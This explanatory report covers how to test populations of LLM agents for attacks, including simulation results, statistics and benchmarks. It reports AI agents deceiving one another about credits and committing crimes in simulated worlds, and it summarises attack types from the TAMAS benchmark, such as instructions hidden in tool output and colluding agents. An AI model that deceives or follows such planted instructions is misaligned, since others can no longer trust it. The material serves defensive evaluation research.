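### Five worlds with the same rules

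*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart populations can end up without an attacker. Its five simulated worlds each had ten agents in roles such as scientist and conflict mediator. The agents could move between more than 40 places, use more than 120 tools and pass proposals with 70% of the vote. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. The worlds differed only in their language models. All started in the same state and were set to run for 15 days.

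| Model | Agents alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes cast |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

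Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes in the Grok world. If researchers had planted a hostile agent there and had not also run the simulation without it, they could easily have blamed that agent for the collapse.

Which world looks safest depends on the outcome measured. The Claude agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits when the ledger showed it had credits left. Akkil and colleagues classify approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, so the Claude world's 98% approval rate is weak evidence of healthy government.

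Some models' agents behaved differently when they shared a world with agents running on other models. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in a Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents committed no violations in their own world and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute such changes to the norms of the surrounding population.

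The drop for Grok is large, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok world collapsed so early that the two groups faced different conditions. Agents running the same model also varied widely, with the three Gemini agents in the mixed world breaking rules in 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8% of their actions. Claude's three violations are too few to show a trend.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern, but they publish figures from one representative run per world and make no statistical claims about the models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) used the same agent profiles with a later Grok model and ran 95 worlds, with three or five main runs per condition.

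Other researchers have directly measured how much clean runs vary. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds and compared the runs with 30 separate periods on a real forum. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reran rule-based models to measure how closely they matched a reference when only chance varied, then used their average score of 0.911 as the benchmark for language-model versions.

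### Believable agents and valid results

Simulated groups may vary too little. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that cooperation differed less between simulated groups than between human ones. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half checked how much agents' behaviour varied. Most of those that checked found less variation than among people. An attack's effect could therefore stand out in a simulation even though it would fall within the normal range for human groups.

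A test can also miss a weakness if the simulated agents are nearly identical. In Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins in once enough others have done so. If 100 agents each join only after 50 others have, a single attacker who goes first persuades nobody. If instead the first agent needs one predecessor, the second needs two, and so on up to 100, the average threshold is almost the same. But now the attacker sets off the first agent, the two of them set off the second, and eventually all 100 join.

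Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap" for the way flaws in individual agents can grow or shrink at the group level and make the group's results misleading. Agents that converse convincingly can still have this problem. They cite an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This shows that the model can imitate a person in conversation, but not that a thousand copies of it would behave like the people of a town.

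Unrealistic agents can also sometimes produce a realistic pattern. In an example from Wu and colleagues, fairly uniform agents reproduced the segregated neighbourhoods of Thomas Schelling's classic model. Researchers therefore have to check the group result itself. Even for exploratory work, Taillandier and colleagues require a pattern to survive new seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model, and to be refutable with real data. A company that tests its own agents can skip the comparison with people but still needs the other checks.

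### A test procedure

The procedure below combines these audits with lessons from the attacks and defences in earlier experiments. It uses the town of 25 residents who vote on whether to hold a party at the café or in the park.

1. **Fix the collective outcome.** Before the first run, the researchers decide what counts as a changed result, such as a majority for the park, and when they will count the votes. Timing matters because, as Shi and colleagues found for attacks on agents' memories, success against existing defences rose as the conversation continued.
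2. **Run clean repetitions.** The researchers use the same settings with new random seeds and alternate clean and attacked runs, so that any update to the model affects both. They count each run as one result, because 25 residents who have talked to one another do not cast 25 independent votes.
3. **Vary the number and placement of attackers.** They test one, two and four attackers, for example, at hubs, at random positions and at the edge of the network. If the attackers are newcomers, some control runs should include equally talkative newcomers with nothing to promote, because extra residents may change the vote by themselves.
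4. **Measure individual and collective effects separately.** They record how many residents repeat the attacker's message as well as how the town votes. They also try the attack on one resident alone, to see what interaction adds.
5. **Let the attacker adapt.** The attacker learns how the defence works and gets time to look for a way around it. The researchers then measure the best attack in new runs, because the winner of many trials may owe part of its success to luck.
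6. **Measure recovery.** They remove the attacker, let the town continue and record how long the vote takes to return to its clean range, if it does. They also search residents' memories for the attacker's content.
7. **Measure what the defence costs.** They run the defence without an attack and count honest residents flagged, harmless requests refused and changes in the vote. Peigné and colleagues showed why this matters when safety instructions made agents less cooperative.

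The last step requires four groups of runs, clean and attacked, each with and without the defence. Suppose that without the defence, the park wins 10% of clean runs and 45% of attacked runs, and with it, 20% and 30%. The defence has cut the attack's effect from 35 percentage points to 10, but it has also doubled how often the park wins in clean runs. Comparing only the two attacked groups would not reveal this change.

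### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the park wins in 2 of 20 clean runs and 9 of 20 attacked runs. If the attack had no effect, the 11 park wins would be spread at random over the 40 runs, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them fell among the clean runs would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}}$$

Adding the values for $k = 0$, 1 and 2 gives 0.0155. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.031, which is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test and is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The attack probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 7 to 57 percentage points.

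Smaller tests settle much less.

| Park wins, clean runs | Park wins, attacked runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.03 |
| 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.44 |
| 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |

With five runs of each kind, only a difference of at least four park wins gives a p-value below 0.05. If the true rates are 10% and 45%, this test has about an 8% chance of detecting the attack. The chance rises to about 62% with 20 runs of each kind and roughly 80% with 30. With three runs of each kind, even the most extreme result cannot bring the p-value below 0.05. This limits what *Guardrails Between Agents* can establish about yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a world collapsed, although counts of crimes carry more information per run.

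Testing several attacks makes false alarms more likely. *The Butterfly Effect* uses the Holm correction, which for three comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If the 9 wins out of 20 came from the most successful of three attacker placements, a p-value of 0.031 would no longer be significant.

### What common measures leave out

Researchers use several numbers to summarise an attack, and each can hide something important.

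| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal | How often the same result occurs without an attack |
| Infection rate | Share of agents that carry and act on the attacker's content | Changes in the outcome that infect nobody |
| Critical mass | Smallest committed share that overturns a convention in at least half of the runs | Smaller shifts, and the effort of getting agents into position |
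| System Defense Index | How many agents adopt the attacker's answer, and how soon | The group's final decision |

In the example of 20 runs, the attack success rate is 45%, but the park also wins 10% of clean runs. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the attack's effect by ten percentage points.

Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, introduced the System Defense Index for groups that discuss questions with known answers. They leave out agents that gave the attacker's answer from the start. For the remaining $n$ ordinary agents over $T$ rounds, the index for one question is

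$$\text{SDI} = \frac{\bar{t}}{T+1} \cdot \frac{R}{nT}$$

Here $R$ is the number of answers that differ from the attacker's, and $\bar{t}$ is the average round in which an agent first gives the attacker's answer. For agents that never give it, the round is counted as $T+1$. A score of 1 means the attacker persuaded no agents.

Suppose five ordinary agents talk for three rounds. In one discussion, two of them adopt the attacker's answer in round 2 and keep it. In another, four adopt it in round 3. In both cases, $R$ is 11 and $\bar{t}$ is 3.2, so the index is 0.59. But the first discussion ends with two of the five agents holding the attacker's answer, and the second ends with four.

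The index is more useful for comparing how quickly attacks persuade agents. Zhang and colleagues found that it fell from 0.81 with one attacker to 0.68 with two when GPT-4.1 mini agents answered knowledge questions. It was usually higher when agents all replied at once to the previous round than when they spoke in turn, because false answers spread more slowly. The groups had at most five ordinary agents, all with the same role. The index also requires one identifiable wrong answer, which a debate about a park does not have.

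### Why a test of small teams does not certify a population

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for teams of four agents. It has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks across education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The six types of attack are instructions added to the user's request, false claims of authority, instructions hidden in a tool's output, one agent that produces errors, agents that collude and agents that contradict each other. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the details of their models.

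Kavathekar and colleagues tested attacks on ten models. Instructions added to the request succeeded 81% of the time on average with a central coordinator. False claims of authority succeeded 82% of the time when agents chose whom to hand the task to. Instructions hidden in a tool's output succeeded 27% of the time with the coordinator and 56% when agents took fixed turns.

Collusion usually succeeded in less than a fifth of cases, partly because the benchmark gives a lower score when only one of the two colluding agents completes its harmful task. This happened in several cases, and even one such action might be enough to harm a hospital.

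The benchmark also combines safety with the share of harmless tasks completed. The reported scores match the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{ERS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{safety} \cdot \text{task completion}}{\text{safety} + \text{task completion}}$$

GPT-4 with a central coordinator scored 35 for safety and 69 for task completion, for a combined score of 47. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so a team cannot get a high score by refusing everything.

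Some results depended heavily on the software framework that connected the agents. Teams running on Llama 3.1 8B and taking turns in a fixed order had a safety score of 14 in AutoGen and 91 in CrewAI. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 18 in AutoGen and 16 in CrewAI. A model's safety score in one framework may therefore not hold in another, even for a team of the same size.

Extending such a score to a population is even harder. *TAMAS* mainly checks whether agents carry out a harmful action, so it can detect attacks on individuals, but it does not measure a shared convention or an average opinion. A test on a team of four also cannot show how an attack spreads through a large network or how many committed agents it would take to overturn a convention. It would also miss effects of group size like those in the naming game.

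The harmless tasks measure whether a team can do its job, not how much a population's outcome varies between clean runs, so they do not fill this gap. A company could use *TAMAS* as a small first test to find weak agents. It would still have to run the population at several sizes, with attackers in different positions, to learn whether the collective outcome survives an attack.
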